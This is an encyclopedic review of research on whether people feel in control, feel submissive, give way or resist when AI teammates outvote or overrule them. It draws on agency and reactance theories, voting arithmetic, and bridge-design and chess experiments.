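# Sense of control and submissiveness when machines overrule people in human-AI teams

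## What it means to be overruled by a machine

In a human-AI team, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems work on a shared task. In most such teams, the AI system advises and a person decides, but in some the system has the authority to overrule a person. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether people who are overruled feel in control or submissive, and whether they give way or resist. Few experiments create this situation directly, so much of what researchers know comes from related studies of people who take a computer's advice, lose votes to other people, or share a control task with software.

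Suppose one person and two AI agents are designing a bridge together, one change at a time. Each member proposes a change and casts one vote, and the team carries out the change the majority prefers. If the person wants to thicken a beam but both agents vote to move a joint, the team moves the joint. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on teams of this kind. After the vote, the team saw whether the decision had helped or harmed the bridge, according to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025).

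A machine overrules a person when the person has made a judgement and the machine's different judgement takes effect instead. AI agents outvote a person when they overrule that person by majority in a team where each member, human or AI, has a vote. A machine that persuades someone to change their mind has not overruled them, because the judgement that takes effect is the person's own.

### Who has the last word

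Most research on people and AI is about machines that give advice, which Hu and colleagues call a "second opinion system". The person hears the machine's view before deciding and can ignore it. Engineers often grade automation on a ten-level scale, from level 1, where a human does everything, to level 10, where the machine decides and acts on its own. This kind of advice is level 4, which *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* describes as a robot proposing an alternative that the human can reject.

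That scale compares one human with one machine, so it does not cover voting. When AI agents can outvote a person, the majority decides, and its members may change from one decision to the next, so the same person can win nine votes in a row and lose the tenth.

A machine can also reverse a decision that a person has already made, as when a ball-tracking system overturns a line judge's call. The machine's decision is final, and the person, who may have announced theirs in front of other people, sees it changed.

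Other machines act before the person can. A car's emergency brake, for example, can engage while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. At level 6 of the ten-level scale, the robot gives the human a limited time to veto its decision before carrying it out, which has much the same effect if the time is too short to use. A machine that acts first does not always overrule the person. Automatic braking overrules a driver who had decided to swerve, but only helps one who had noticed nothing.

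Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that operators of conventional automation commonly deal with a conflict by ignoring the machine and relying on their own judgement. Operators may lose that option once the machine has decision authority. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues expect that when a person has to accept the machine's judgement, a disagreement about the task can become more like a personal quarrel, as it does between human colleagues. They base this prediction on human teams and call their theory preliminary.

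Having the final say does not guarantee control over a decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that judges, doctors and caseworkers who use AI support remain responsible for the final decision, yet the system can shape their judgement by shifting their attention and confidence. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use what an AI has produced does not give a person control over the action the AI carries out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts AI agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. An approver has more say, but the paper lists how to stop approvals from becoming meaningless as an open design question.

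### How much control a vote carries

Actual control is how much a person's choice changes the outcome, regardless of how much control the person feels. In a vote, it is how often the person's vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the result because the other votes are split.

A simple case shows how small this can be. Suppose the bridge team has two options, A and B, and each AI agent independently favours A with probability *q*. The person's vote matters only if the agents disagree. The first agent may favour A and the second B, with probability *q*(1 − *q*), or the reverse, with the same probability. So

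P(human vote is pivotal) = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Comparing results directly gives the same figure. If the person votes for A, A wins unless both agents favour B, so its probability of winning is 1 − (1 − *q*)². If the person votes for B, A wins only when both agents favour A, which has probability *q*². The effect of the person's choice is the difference between these probabilities, 2*q*(1 − *q*).

| Chance that each agent favours A (*q*) | A wins if the person votes A | A wins if the person votes B | Human vote is pivotal |
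|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 (rounded) | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the row for *q* = 0.9, a person who also likes A gets A 99 times in 100 and might well conclude that voting works. But A would have won 81 times in 100 even if that person had voted against it. Someone who usually disagrees with the agents will find this out sooner than someone who usually agrees with them.

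Assuming that the agents vote independently also overstates the person's control. Two agents built on the same model, or trained on the same data, will probably tend to favour the same option. If ρ is the correlation between their votes, the probability that they disagree and the person decides is 2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − ρ). At *q* = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the person decides only 9 votes in 100 despite having an equal vote, and if the agents always agree, the person decides none.

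The formula doesn't account for a third proposal, which a real team may have, or for the influence of a person who can persuade an agent before the vote. It also measures only control, so it doesn't show whether the team chose well. If A is the better design, agents that nearly always choose it are doing their job, and the person's lack of control doesn't make the bridge worse.

On the same scale, a person who can freely reject a machine's advice has full control, scored as 1. If the machine reviews one in five of the person's decisions, chosen regardless of what the person decided, and imposes its own verdict on those, the person's control is 0.8. This is far more than the 0.18 a person has with an equal vote beside two like-minded agents, although having a decision reversed sounds harsher.

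### Feeling in control, feeling submissive and giving way

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and, through them, events. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is a background sense of control that accompanies voluntary movement when people aren't thinking about it. The judgement is a conclusion about who caused something, and it draws on beliefs and context. The two can differ. For example, someone alone in a room who gets an unexpected result from an action may lack the feeling but still conclude that they must have caused the result. Explicit agency is what people report when a researcher asks how much control they had.

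People can feel in control when they are not. Moore's examples include the buttons at many pedestrian crossings, which do nothing because a timer runs the lights, and the St. Louis cab drivers whom the sociologist James Henslin watched playing craps in the 1960s. The drivers threw the dice hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Similarly, a person whose two AI teammates always vote together may feel in control because they happen to share the agents' taste, even though their own vote never changes the result. People can also make the opposite mistake. After losing a few votes, a person may feel powerless even though the agents split half the time, which leaves the person with the deciding vote.

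Dominance-submissiveness is a dimension of reported emotion that runs from feeling in control to feeling controlled. It comes from a 1974 model by the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell, which describes any emotional state by its pleasure, arousal and dominance. "Submissive" here describes a feeling rather than behavior, so a person can feel submissive while arguing furiously. Both ends of the dimension include pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Mehrabian (1996) places anger, relaxation and boldness at the dominant end, and infatuation, anxiety, fear and loneliness at the submissive end. A person who gets angry when outvoted by two machines might therefore score as more dominant than one who shrugs and feels a little lost.

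Yielding, by contrast, is the behaviour of giving up one's own judgement for the machine's, whether or not one feels submissive. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, contains clear cases of people who followed a machine and felt no loss of control. Participants who saw an AI model's reasoning treated it as a guide to the correct answer. One of them said, "I felt that the authorship was mine", and described having decided alone. A participant who had faced other people's opinions instead spoke of pressure and tension. Nobody overruled these participants, so their remarks show only that people can yield without feeling submissive. Conversely, someone who expects to lose every vote and feels controlled by the agents, but still votes for the thicker beam each time, would feel submissive without having yielded.

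### How researchers measure these things

The most direct way to measure people's sense of control is to ask them. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014), people pressed a key, heard a tone and were then asked, "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" They answered on a nine-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Other studies ask people to rate their control over the outcome of each trial. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (2021) mentions two worries about such ratings. Participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and once they know the result, they may revise their memory of how much control they had. Researchers who show people the outcome before asking about control need to account for outcome valence,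 which is whether the result was good or bad for the person or team.

Responsibility ratings resemble control ratings but measure something different. A person can feel responsible for an outcome they could not control, or have full control and not feel responsible for the result. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gave 302 people a scenario about discrimination in bank lending and had them rate responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. Those who worked beside an AI gave an average rating of 47.81, against 40.81 for those who worked beside a human, a small difference (0.24 standard deviations). Showing that an AI partner makes people feel more in control would require a question about control. Responsibility ratings are also prone to self-serving bias, the tendency to claim more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones.

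Self-confidence is different again, because it concerns how highly people rate their own judgement. Someone can be sure their design is better while knowing they have lost the vote. Hu and colleagues tracked self-confidence and emotional reactions as separate outcomes, perhaps for this reason.

Two common instruments measure dominance-submissiveness. Mehrabian and Russell's scale asks for 18 ratings on pairs of adjectives. The Self-Assessment Manikin asks for only three, one on each of three rows of cartoon figures for pleasure, arousal and dominance. On the dominance row, the figure grows from tiny to large. When Bradley and Lang (1994), in *Measuring emotion*, had people rate their reactions to a series of pictures with both instruments, the results agreed closely for pleasure and arousal but differed for dominance. Bradley and Lang thought the manikin might track the person's own response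 better. Because of this difference, dominance scores from studies that use different instruments are not directly comparable.

*Pleasure, arousal, dominance* (Bakker, van der Voordt and colleagues, 2014) traces forty years of disagreement over the dominance dimension. The 1974 version used adjectives such as controlling, influential and autonomous, and later researchers used other lists. Russell himself came to regard dominance as a matter of thought more than emotion. Many researchers dropped it because it explained little of the variation in people's answers. Bakker and colleagues would keep it, but as a dimension of action, since the literature consistently ties it to how free or restricted a person's behaviour is. That reading seems apt for someone whom a machine has just overruled. It also means that a low score may reflect an accurate observation ("I could not do what I wanted") without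 any distress.

When the other party is a machine, judging the AI agent to be powerful is also likely to be confused with reporting that one feels controlled. The two do tend to go together. Mehrabian found that people felt less dominant when the thing in front of them seemed more potent. A questionnaire still needs separate questions for each.

Temporal binding, which many call intentional binding, is the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its effect. Researchers use it to measure agency indirectly, without asking people about control. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes the two usual procedures. In one, people watch a fast clock hand and report where it stood when they pressed a key and when they heard the resulting tone. In the other, they estimate the interval directly. After a voluntary press, the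 two events seem closer together than they were.

It is doubtful that temporal binding captures what people mean by feeling in control. Dewey and Knoblich gave 78 people a binding task, a loudness task (tones that people trigger themselves can seem quieter) and the nine-point ratings. The group as a whole showed clear binding, but people with stronger binding did not report more agency, and the two indirect measures did not correlate with each other. The sample was large enough to detect correlations of about 0.3, so the study could have missed a weaker link. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) also found no significant correlation between binding and questionnaire scores, in patients or in the comparison group. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) argues that binding mostly reflects an inference about what caused what, because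 newer studies find comparable binding where nobody intended the action. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) treats the question as still open. For now, a change in binding is evidence about how people perceive an action and its effect, but only weak evidence about whether they would say they were in charge.

Timing also limits the use of binding. Limerick and colleagues report that for a simple key press, binding breaks down when the effect comes more than about 650 milliseconds later, though it still occurred at 2,250 milliseconds in a flight-simulator task. Dewey and Knoblich cite work that found it at four seconds. Binding is therefore much better suited to cases where a machine takes over a movement or acts a moment before the person does than to a design vote, where members first weigh several proposals and the result arrives only after everyone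 has voted.

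## What psychological theories predict

Six psychological theories help predict how the person in the bridge team reacts when both AI agents vote against them and the agents' choice then turns out well or badly. The theories were developed for other situations, such as moving an arm or receiving a work quota, so any prediction about an outvoted team member is an inference from them. Four of the theories are about the sense of agency, while reactance theory is about the urge to resist and the theory of voice is about whether a decision seems fair.

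### Matching predictions and goals

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. When someone reaches for a light switch, the brain turns the goal (light on) into a motor command. It also uses a copy of that command, the efference copy, to predict what the person is about to see and feel. Once the hand has moved, the brain compares the prediction with what happened. As Moore explains, the person feels agency if the two match and does not if they differ. The model explains why people can't tickle themselves, because the brain has already predicted the touch and so the touch feels weaker. The model also fits the finding that delaying or distorting the visible result of a movement lowers the sense of agency, a finding that *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) describes as consistent.

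In the bridge vote, pressing the button registers a vote as expected, so the person should feel in control of voting. But the person wanted to thicken a beam and instead sees a joint move. Because this mismatch occurs before anyone knows whether the bridge is stronger, the model predicts a low sense of agency over the change whether the outcome is good or bad. The prediction doesn't depend on who caused the mismatch, so it is the same for two human teammates as for two AI agents. The person may also notice the loss of control more than any control they had earlier. According to *From action intentions to action effects*, people rarely have a clear experience of agency but readily recognise when it fails.

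The model fits a vote poorly, because no motor command can predict how two other members will vote. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, consider it useful for explaining control over one's own body but usually insufficient for explaining control over external events. For a car that shares control with its driver, they suggest a higher-level comparison between what the driver intends and what the car does. By that comparison, a person who intended to thicken the beam and was outvoted would still find a mismatch.

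A more serious objection is that predictions may not matter at all. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) asked people to hit a target on a screen by moving a pen across a graphics tablet, with their arm covered and the cursor hidden. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. If the comparator model is right, people whose movement has missed should predict red and feel less control when they see green. Instead, in both experiments, with 16 participants each, people reported high control when the target turned green, and the size of the miss made no discernible difference. Schreiner and colleagues conclude that people compare the result with their goal, not with a prediction.

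This change matters for overruling because a team member has goals at more than one level. A member who wanted a thicker beam in order to make the bridge stronger should still feel in control after losing the vote, provided that moving the joint strengthened the bridge. If the thicker beam was itself the goal, the member has failed whatever happens to the bridge.

### Wegner's three conditions

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people infer their own agency much as they infer that one billiard ball has moved another. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) named three conditions for this inference. The thought of an action must come shortly before the action (priority), fit it (consistency) and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity). When all three hold, people feel that they willed the action, even if their thought did not cause it.

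Overruling mostly preserves priority, since the person was thinking about the design just before it changed. A long deliberation could weaken it, because Wegner and Wheatley estimate that a thought must occur within about 3 seconds of an action, or at most about 30, to feel like its cause. Consistency fails because the person thought of a beam but a joint moved. Exclusivity fails too, because the two agents that voted for the joint are an obvious alternative cause.

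A good outcome can partly restore the consistency between what a person had in mind and what happens. Wegner and Wheatley point out that people who attempt a task usually picture success. An outvoted person should therefore feel more agency if the bridge gets stronger than if it gets weaker, though less than someone who won the vote. However, Wegner and Wheatley also suggest that people who expect the worst may feel that they willed it when it happens. Someone who warned that moving the joint would weaken the bridge was thinking of that result, so failure would be consistent with the thought, although the agents' votes would still be the more obvious cause.

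Their main experiment shows that a well-timed thought can make people feel they intended something another person did. Fifty-one students each shared a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. The pair moved a cursor over a picture of small objects while the student heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On some trials, the partner forced the cursor to stop on the object the student had heard named. Students then rated how far they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100. Shepherd (2015) reports in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that the average rating was 44 when students heard the word 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when they heard it 5 seconds before.

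An AI teammate's proposal might work like the word in the headphones. If the agents announce before the vote that they want to move the joint, the person will be thinking of that change when it happens and may feel more involved in it. However, the students found it hard to tell who had stopped the cursor, whereas a vote count shows who voted for what.

A rival cause can weaken people's sense of agency even when it does nothing. In other experiments described by Wegner and Wheatley, participants answered easy yes-or-no questions by pressing keys while a partner's fingers rested on theirs. The partner heard no questions and made no relevant movements, yet participants credited the partner with 37% of the influence on the answers. The more people see a machine as an agent, the stronger a rival cause it should be. In *Rethinking personhood and agency*, Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) describe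 earlier research in which people's sense of agency tended to fall when they perceived an AI system as having more agency, even if their actual control stayed the same.

Wegner went further and argued that the experience of will is generally an illusion. Shepherd objects that the experiments show only that this experience is malleable. Vision is also malleable, yet it is usually accurate. In another of Wegner's studies, people looked in a mirror and saw someone else's arms in place of their own. They reported little control even when they heard an instruction for each movement, although the instructions raised their average rating of control and will from 2.05 to 3.00 on a seven-point scale. If Shepherd is right, people in a voting team should usually have a fair idea of how much their vote counts, and misjudge it mainly when the cause of the result is unclear.

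### Inferring control from the outcome

People may also judge their control by what happens after an action. In Moore's theory of cue integration, people combine several kinds of evidence, including motor predictions, earlier thoughts and the outcome, and give more weight to the more reliable ones. Moore cites a temporal binding experiment in which a tone followed a key press either often or less often. When the tone was likely, binding occurred even on trials without it, but when it was unlikely, binding occurred only if it sounded. The tone seems to have changed how people perceived a press they had already made.

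People can predict almost nothing about the result of a vote from the movement of pressing a button, so their sense of control should depend heavily on the outcome. An outvoted person should feel fairly in control after a good outcome and much less so after a bad one. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describe related evidence from a game in which people steered a dot while a computer ignored their incorrect commands. When a delay made the game very difficult, people felt more in control with this help than when the computer carried out every command. In a similar experiment, the increase persisted even when people knew that they did better because of the computer. By overruling them on a small scale, the computer reduced their actual control but helped them succeed.

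Self-serving bias could produce the same pattern, because people like to claim successes. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule it out in their target task, where every hit was both intended and welcome. The bias could work in either direction for someone who has lost a vote. A person who identifies with the team can claim a stronger bridge as a success, while a person who cares more about having been right may be embarrassed by it and gratified by a weaker one ("I voted against it"). The second person could disclaim responsibility for the failure and become more self-confident.

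Cue integration is so flexible that it is hard to refute. As Schreiner and colleagues note, its defenders can explain a missing effect of motor prediction by saying that people had stopped using that cue. In a voting team, the vote count is a reliable sign that the person lost, so by Moore's rule it should outweigh the outcome. If people rely on the outcome anyway, the theory needs a further explanation, such as self-serving bias.

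### Whether a machine can belong to the "we"

People who act together often talk about what "we" did. Wegner and Wheatley suggested that someone who knows what the group was thinking of doing, and then sees the group do it, may experience the group's will instead of their own. Later researchers developed this idea into a theory of joint agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe a "we-mode", in which people automatically track their partners' attention, performance and beliefs. Partners with a common goal predict what they will achieve together as well as what each will do, and they feel agency over the joint result if it matches their prediction. In the strongest form of joint agency, called we-agency, people distinguish less clearly between themselves and their partners.

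*Social Agency as a continuum* counts differing actions as cooperation if they complement each other in serving a shared aim. A losing vote might count as cooperation if the person sees weighing up alternatives as part of good design. The person could then keep some sense of agency through the team after a good outcome ("we made it stronger") and, to a lesser degree, after a bad one. The outcome probably matters because people's ratings tend to move towards shared control when a joint task succeeds (Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues, 2024, *Sense of agency in joint action*). If the person doesn't regard the agents as cooperating, or can't predict what they will do, the agents' presence should instead interfere with the person's own sense of agency.

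Le Besnerais and colleagues would abandon the concept of we-agency until better evidence appears. If people's sense of personal agency merged into the group's, they should report less of it when they act in unison. In a study where people made the same movements at the same time, participants felt they influenced each other, but their ratings of their own agency did not fall. Le Besnerais and colleagues suggest that people keep separate but linked senses of agency for themselves and their partner. If so, an outvoted person could not simply replace lost personal control with a share in the group's.

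Researchers also dispute whether a machine can be such a partner. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which a participant and a hidden partner both pressed keys to cause a tone. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* explains that the participant actually caused every tone. With a human partner, participants showed temporal binding no matter whom they believed to have caused the tone. With a computer partner, they showed none, even when they believed they had caused it. Le Besnerais and colleagues find the same loss of binding across several studies with computers or robots. If binding reflects the sense of agency, people working with a machine don't form a "we" with it, and they also lose some of their own sense of agency.

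A newer experiment did not find this difference. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), people used motorised arms to move a cursor to a virtual button. When two people worked together, the cursor stayed at the midpoint between their positions, and each could feel the other pulling. Overall, binding was no stronger with a human partner than with a computer partner or alone. Among human pairs, those who reported more agency also showed stronger binding, but this was not the case with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how predictable a movement is, which would make it poor evidence about who belongs to the "we". In both experiments, the partners worked towards the same effect, and neither experiment involved a partner being outvoted.

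Pagliari and colleagues expect people's sense of agency to depend partly on how well they understand the machine. An opaque AI system would tend to interfere with that sense, while one that shows its intended actions could give people a feeling of shared control.

### The urge to resist

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that one feels has been taken away. In the theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, it arises when people believe they are free to do something and someone or something then threatens or removes that freedom. The urge grows with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat. People may do the forbidden thing anyway, find it more attractive than before or become hostile towards whoever took the freedom away.

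Reactance, the urge to regain a lost freedom, might lead a designer who was outvoted on a thicker beam to propose it again, become fonder of the idea or start voting against the agents on principle. The urge should appear as soon as the team announces the vote, even if the outcome turns out to be good. A bad outcome would give the person another reason to resist. The strength of reactance depends largely on what freedom the person thought they had. Someone who joined the team knowing that the majority decides may feel little reactance after losing a vote, while someone who had already made a decision has more to resent if a machine reverses it. Because anger counts as a dominant emotion, a person strongly angered by the loss of freedom may not report feeling submissive at all.

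In principle, a machine can provoke reactance just as a person can, since even an impersonal obstacle can remove a freedom. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, looked for reactance to something milder than being overruled. Participants decided how much money to give to another person, and some first saw an AI system's prediction of their choice. Those who saw the prediction gave less than the baseline group, but participants gave least when a human overseer had deliberately withheld the prediction. The human's decision may therefore have provoked them more than the AI's prediction did. However, giving less is only an indirect sign of reactance.

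Reactance is difficult to test because researchers often infer it from the resistance it is supposed to explain. The basic theory also does not explain why some people give up. In 1975, Camille Wortman and Brehm proposed that people who expect to have control resist at first, but become helpless once repeated failure convinces them that they have none. If so, someone might resist after losing the first few votes but give in by the twentieth, and an experiment with only a few votes would miss the change.

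### Being heard without getting one's way

Someone who loses a vote has at least had a say. Research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how people make decisions, suggests that having a say matters even when it changes nothing. In a classic 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to do a task with a set work goal. Some could give their views before the experimenter set the goal, some could do so only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and others had no say. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who never spoke did.

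People may value having a voice because it could influence the decision, or because being heard shows that others respect them. Influence can't explain why speaking after the decision helped, so respect probably plays a part. If so, an outvoted person should find the decision fairer than someone the agents never consulted, whether the bridge gets stronger or weaker. A bad outcome may still make the decision seem less fair than a good one would.

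If people value having a voice because of its influence, it shouldn't matter to them whether the other voters are machines. But if they value it as a sign of respect, they may care little about a vote that only software counts, unless they think the software's designers or a human teammate will notice it.

People who have a say but keep getting bad results may feel worse treated than people who have no say, which Robert Folger described in the 1970s as a "frustration effect". Two agents that always vote together could produce this effect, because the person votes every time but never decides the outcome. Someone may also accept that a vote was fair and still feel submissive, because a fair vote does not necessarily give them control.

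### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Overruled, good outcome | Overruled, bad outcome | Does it matter that the other party is a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator model | Low sense of agency | Equally low | No |
| Comparator model with goals in place of predictions | High if the goal was a stronger bridge, low if it was a thicker beam | Low | No |
| Wegner's three conditions | Reduced, but success makes up for some of the loss | Low | Yes: the more it seems like an agent, the lower the person's sense of agency |
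| Inference from the outcome | Fairly high | Low | Not directly |
| Joint agency | Partly kept, through the team | Weaker, but still shared | Yes, if the person doesn't count it as part of the "we" |
| Reactance | Urge to resist | Urge to resist, perhaps stronger | Perhaps less than with a human who acts deliberately |
| Voice | Fairer than having no say | Also fairer than having no say | Yes, if being heard matters as a sign of respect |

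The theories differ most clearly on whether a good outcome can make up for losing the vote. Testing this requires good and bad outcomes both for people who won the vote and for people who lost it. If the comparator model is right, ratings of control should depend on who won. If people infer control from the outcome, ratings should depend mainly on how the bridge turned out. Wegner's conditions imply that both matter. Because a person can get an unwanted change that works or a wanted change that fails, this design also separates whether people wanted a change from whether it worked, which Schreiner and colleagues could not do.

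It would help to ask people how much control they feel after the vote and again after they learn the result. A mismatch with what they wanted, or an urge to resist, should already affect their first answer, while an inference from the outcome can affect only the second.

Wegner's conditions and joint agency have opposite implications for how human-like an AI teammate should be. A more human-like agent is a stronger rival cause, which should lower the person's sense of agency, but it may also be easier to accept as part of the "we", which should raise it. To test this, teammates must cast the same votes whether participants believe they are people, human-like agents or plain software.

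A comparison between machine and human teammates has to keep the teammates' votes the same. People cast the deciding vote less often beside agents that always agree than beside human teammates who sometimes split, so they might feel less in control with the machines simply because they have less control.

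## Experiments in which AI teammates have a vote

Few researchers have given an AI agent a vote equal to a person's and then let the majority decide. The bridge experiment in *How Being Outvoted by AI Teammates Impacts Human-AI Collaboration* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the subject of this report, because its two AI agents can outvote the one human on the team. A study of essay-ranking committees instead put two teachers with one AI system. Several other experiments have no binding vote but are relevant to people's confidence in their own judgement and their standing in the team, both of which might suffer when they are outvoted.

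### Outvoted on a bridge

A truss is a frame of straight bars joined at their ends, and many railway bridges use one. Designing a truss suits an experiment on voting because people do it in steps, each of which makes the design better or worse.

Hu and colleagues varied how the votes fell and how well the agents performed, with low-performing agents being frequently wrong. With three members and three proposals, the votes can fall in four ways if the person votes for their own idea. Both agents may back the person, or only one may, which is enough to win. If both agents back the same rival proposal, they outvote the person. If all three members vote for their own ideas, nobody has a majority. The abstract names two of these scenarios, one in which the agents agree with the person and one in which they outvote the person.

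Hu and colleagues called the outcome of a vote advantageous if it was better than what the person had wanted to do, and disadvantageous if it was worse. A change could therefore strengthen the bridge and still count as disadvantageous, because the person's idea would have strengthened it more. The distinction doesn't apply when the agents agree with the person, since the team then does what the person wanted.

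Hu and colleagues found that people whom the agents outvoted showed no strong negative emotional reaction if the team's choice turned out to be advantageous, though they may have had a weak one. This is the most direct evidence available on how people feel when AI teammates overrule them. Because the finding is tied to a good outcome, it suggests, but doesn't establish, that people minded more when the agents outvoted them and were wrong.

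The result also doesn't show whether people felt in control. The abstract reports on negative emotion and self-confidence, but doesn't mention dominance-submissiveness or any rating of control. One person who isn't upset may feel in charge, while another may have accepted that the agents are in charge. Mehrabian's model would place these two people at opposite ends of the dominance dimension, although both would score low on a measure of negative emotion.

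The finding is some evidence against a simple version of reactance theory, in which losing the freedom to choose is enough to make people angry. But people could be annoyed when the votes come in and get over it once the bridge proves stronger. Only a rating taken between the vote and the result would detect that annoyance.

More strangely, Hu and colleagues found that changes in designers' self-confidence did not consistently match the outcomes of the team's choices. One might expect designers to lose confidence when the team's choice beats their own idea, since that is some evidence that they judged badly, and to gain some when the team overrules them and the bridge gets worse, since that proves them right. The finding fits poorly with the idea that people who lose a vote take comfort from the team's failure.

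Hu and colleagues did not vary whether the teammates were human, and the abstract mentions no all-human team. People might take it just as calmly when two human colleagues outvote them and turn out to be right, in which case the finding is about losing votes and has little to do with AI. Experiments on human majority votes can fill part of this gap, though they use other tasks. The stakes were also low, since a failed truss in an experiment doesn't hurt anyone. Because the researchers set the voting pattern, participants presumably couldn't persuade the agents with a good argument, as people sometimes can with colleagues.

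### How one bad agent spoils a vote

Hu and colleagues also found that a single low-performing agent could significantly worsen the team's performance. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen even though a majority vote is supposed to protect against one bad voter.

Suppose the team has to choose between two changes, one of which is better. The person picks the better one with probability *p*, and the agents do so with probabilities *a* and *b*, all independently. When the agents agree, they settle the matter. When they split, the person decides. So

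P(team is right) = *ab* + *p*[*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)].

In the table, the person is right 60% of the time, good agents 80% and bad agents 20%. The agents' accuracy levels come from an earlier chess experiment by some of the same researchers. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Agents | Team is right | Person has the deciding vote | Person is outvoted and the team is right | Person is outvoted and the team is wrong |
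|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good | 83% | 32% | 26% | 2% |
| One good, one bad | 57% | 68% | 6% | 10% |
| Two bad | 23% | 32% | 2% | 38% |

With one good agent and one bad one, the team does slightly worse than the person would do alone. The two agents vote against each other most of the time, so the person's vote decides. When the agents agree, they are wrong as often as they are right. The bad agent does more harm than an agent that votes at random, which would leave the team right 70% of the time if paired with a good agent.

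The table also shows why it is hard to isolate how an agent's quality affects people's feelings. Replacing one of two good agents with a bad one raises the share of votes that the person decides from 32% to 68%. A person in the mixed team might report more control simply because they have more, even as the bridge gets worse.

Whether people are outvoted is also closely related to whether they are wrong. A person who loses to two good agents is wrong more than ten times as often as right, while a person who loses to two bad agents is nearly always right. If researchers let real agents vote freely, they could hardly separate the effect of losing from the effect of being wrong. Researchers can produce enough of the rarer cases to compare if they set the votes themselves, as Hu and colleagues did.

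The real task was more complicated, because a team with three proposals could fail to reach a majority, and people could learn which agent to distrust and vote accordingly. Such learning should limit the damage a bad agent does, provided people notice where the bad decisions come from, but earlier work suggests that they often don't.

### Taking the blame for a machine's mistakes

*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the chess experiment with the 80% and 20% agents. Leah Chong and three of the co-authors also worked on the bridge vote. After three practice puzzles, one hundred people solved 30 chess puzzles with the help of an AI system. Each participant first chose a move alone, then saw the system's suggestion and made a final move (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance,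 feedback, human confidence and decisions*). After feedback on the final move, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The accuracy of the suggestions changed during the experiment, from 80% to 20% for some participants and from 20% to 80% for the rest.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* found that poor suggestions from the AI lowered people's confidence in themselves, and that this self-confidence drove whether they accepted the next suggestion. *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, also from Carnegie Mellon, reports that people often blame themselves for the AI's poor performance. Bad advice thus makes people doubt themselves, which makes them rely on more bad advice.

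The feedback may have encouraged this mistake. A player might find a good move, abandon it for the system's bad one and then learn that the final move was bad, but not that the original would have worked. Because the player did make the final move, they would need to think carefully to conclude "I was right and should have ignored the machine" rather than "I am bad at this".

The same group ran a version with trusses, in which people considered one AI teammate's suggestions and then chose the next design change themselves. At first, the AI's accuracy made no difference to their self-confidence. When the accuracy changed partway through, self-confidence fell, whether the AI had got better or worse. People may have blamed themselves for the AI's errors when it got worse, but that doesn't explain the fall when it improved and made fewer errors. Perhaps a suddenly better teammate made people's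 own ideas look weak by comparison, or perhaps any unexplained change was unsettling. People's confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well.

In both experiments, the person made the final choice, so they were partly responsible if it was bad. An outvoted designer whose bridge gets weaker, by contrast, knows that they opposed the change and that someone else proposed it. If people blame themselves only because they accepted the advice, being outvoted should protect their confidence. But Hu and colleagues found no such simple relation between confidence and outcome, so something else must also affect confidence.

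One possible explanation for a change in people's self-confidence is the confidence the AI expresses. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people predicted other people's incomes, first alone, then with an AI system and then alone again. The AI served as an adviser, as a peer or as the decision-maker under human supervision, depending on the group. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* describes how people's self-confidence shifts towards the AI's and says the shift can persist after the AI is gone. A person working with two agents that sounded sure of themselves might therefore become more confident regardless of whether the bridge held up.

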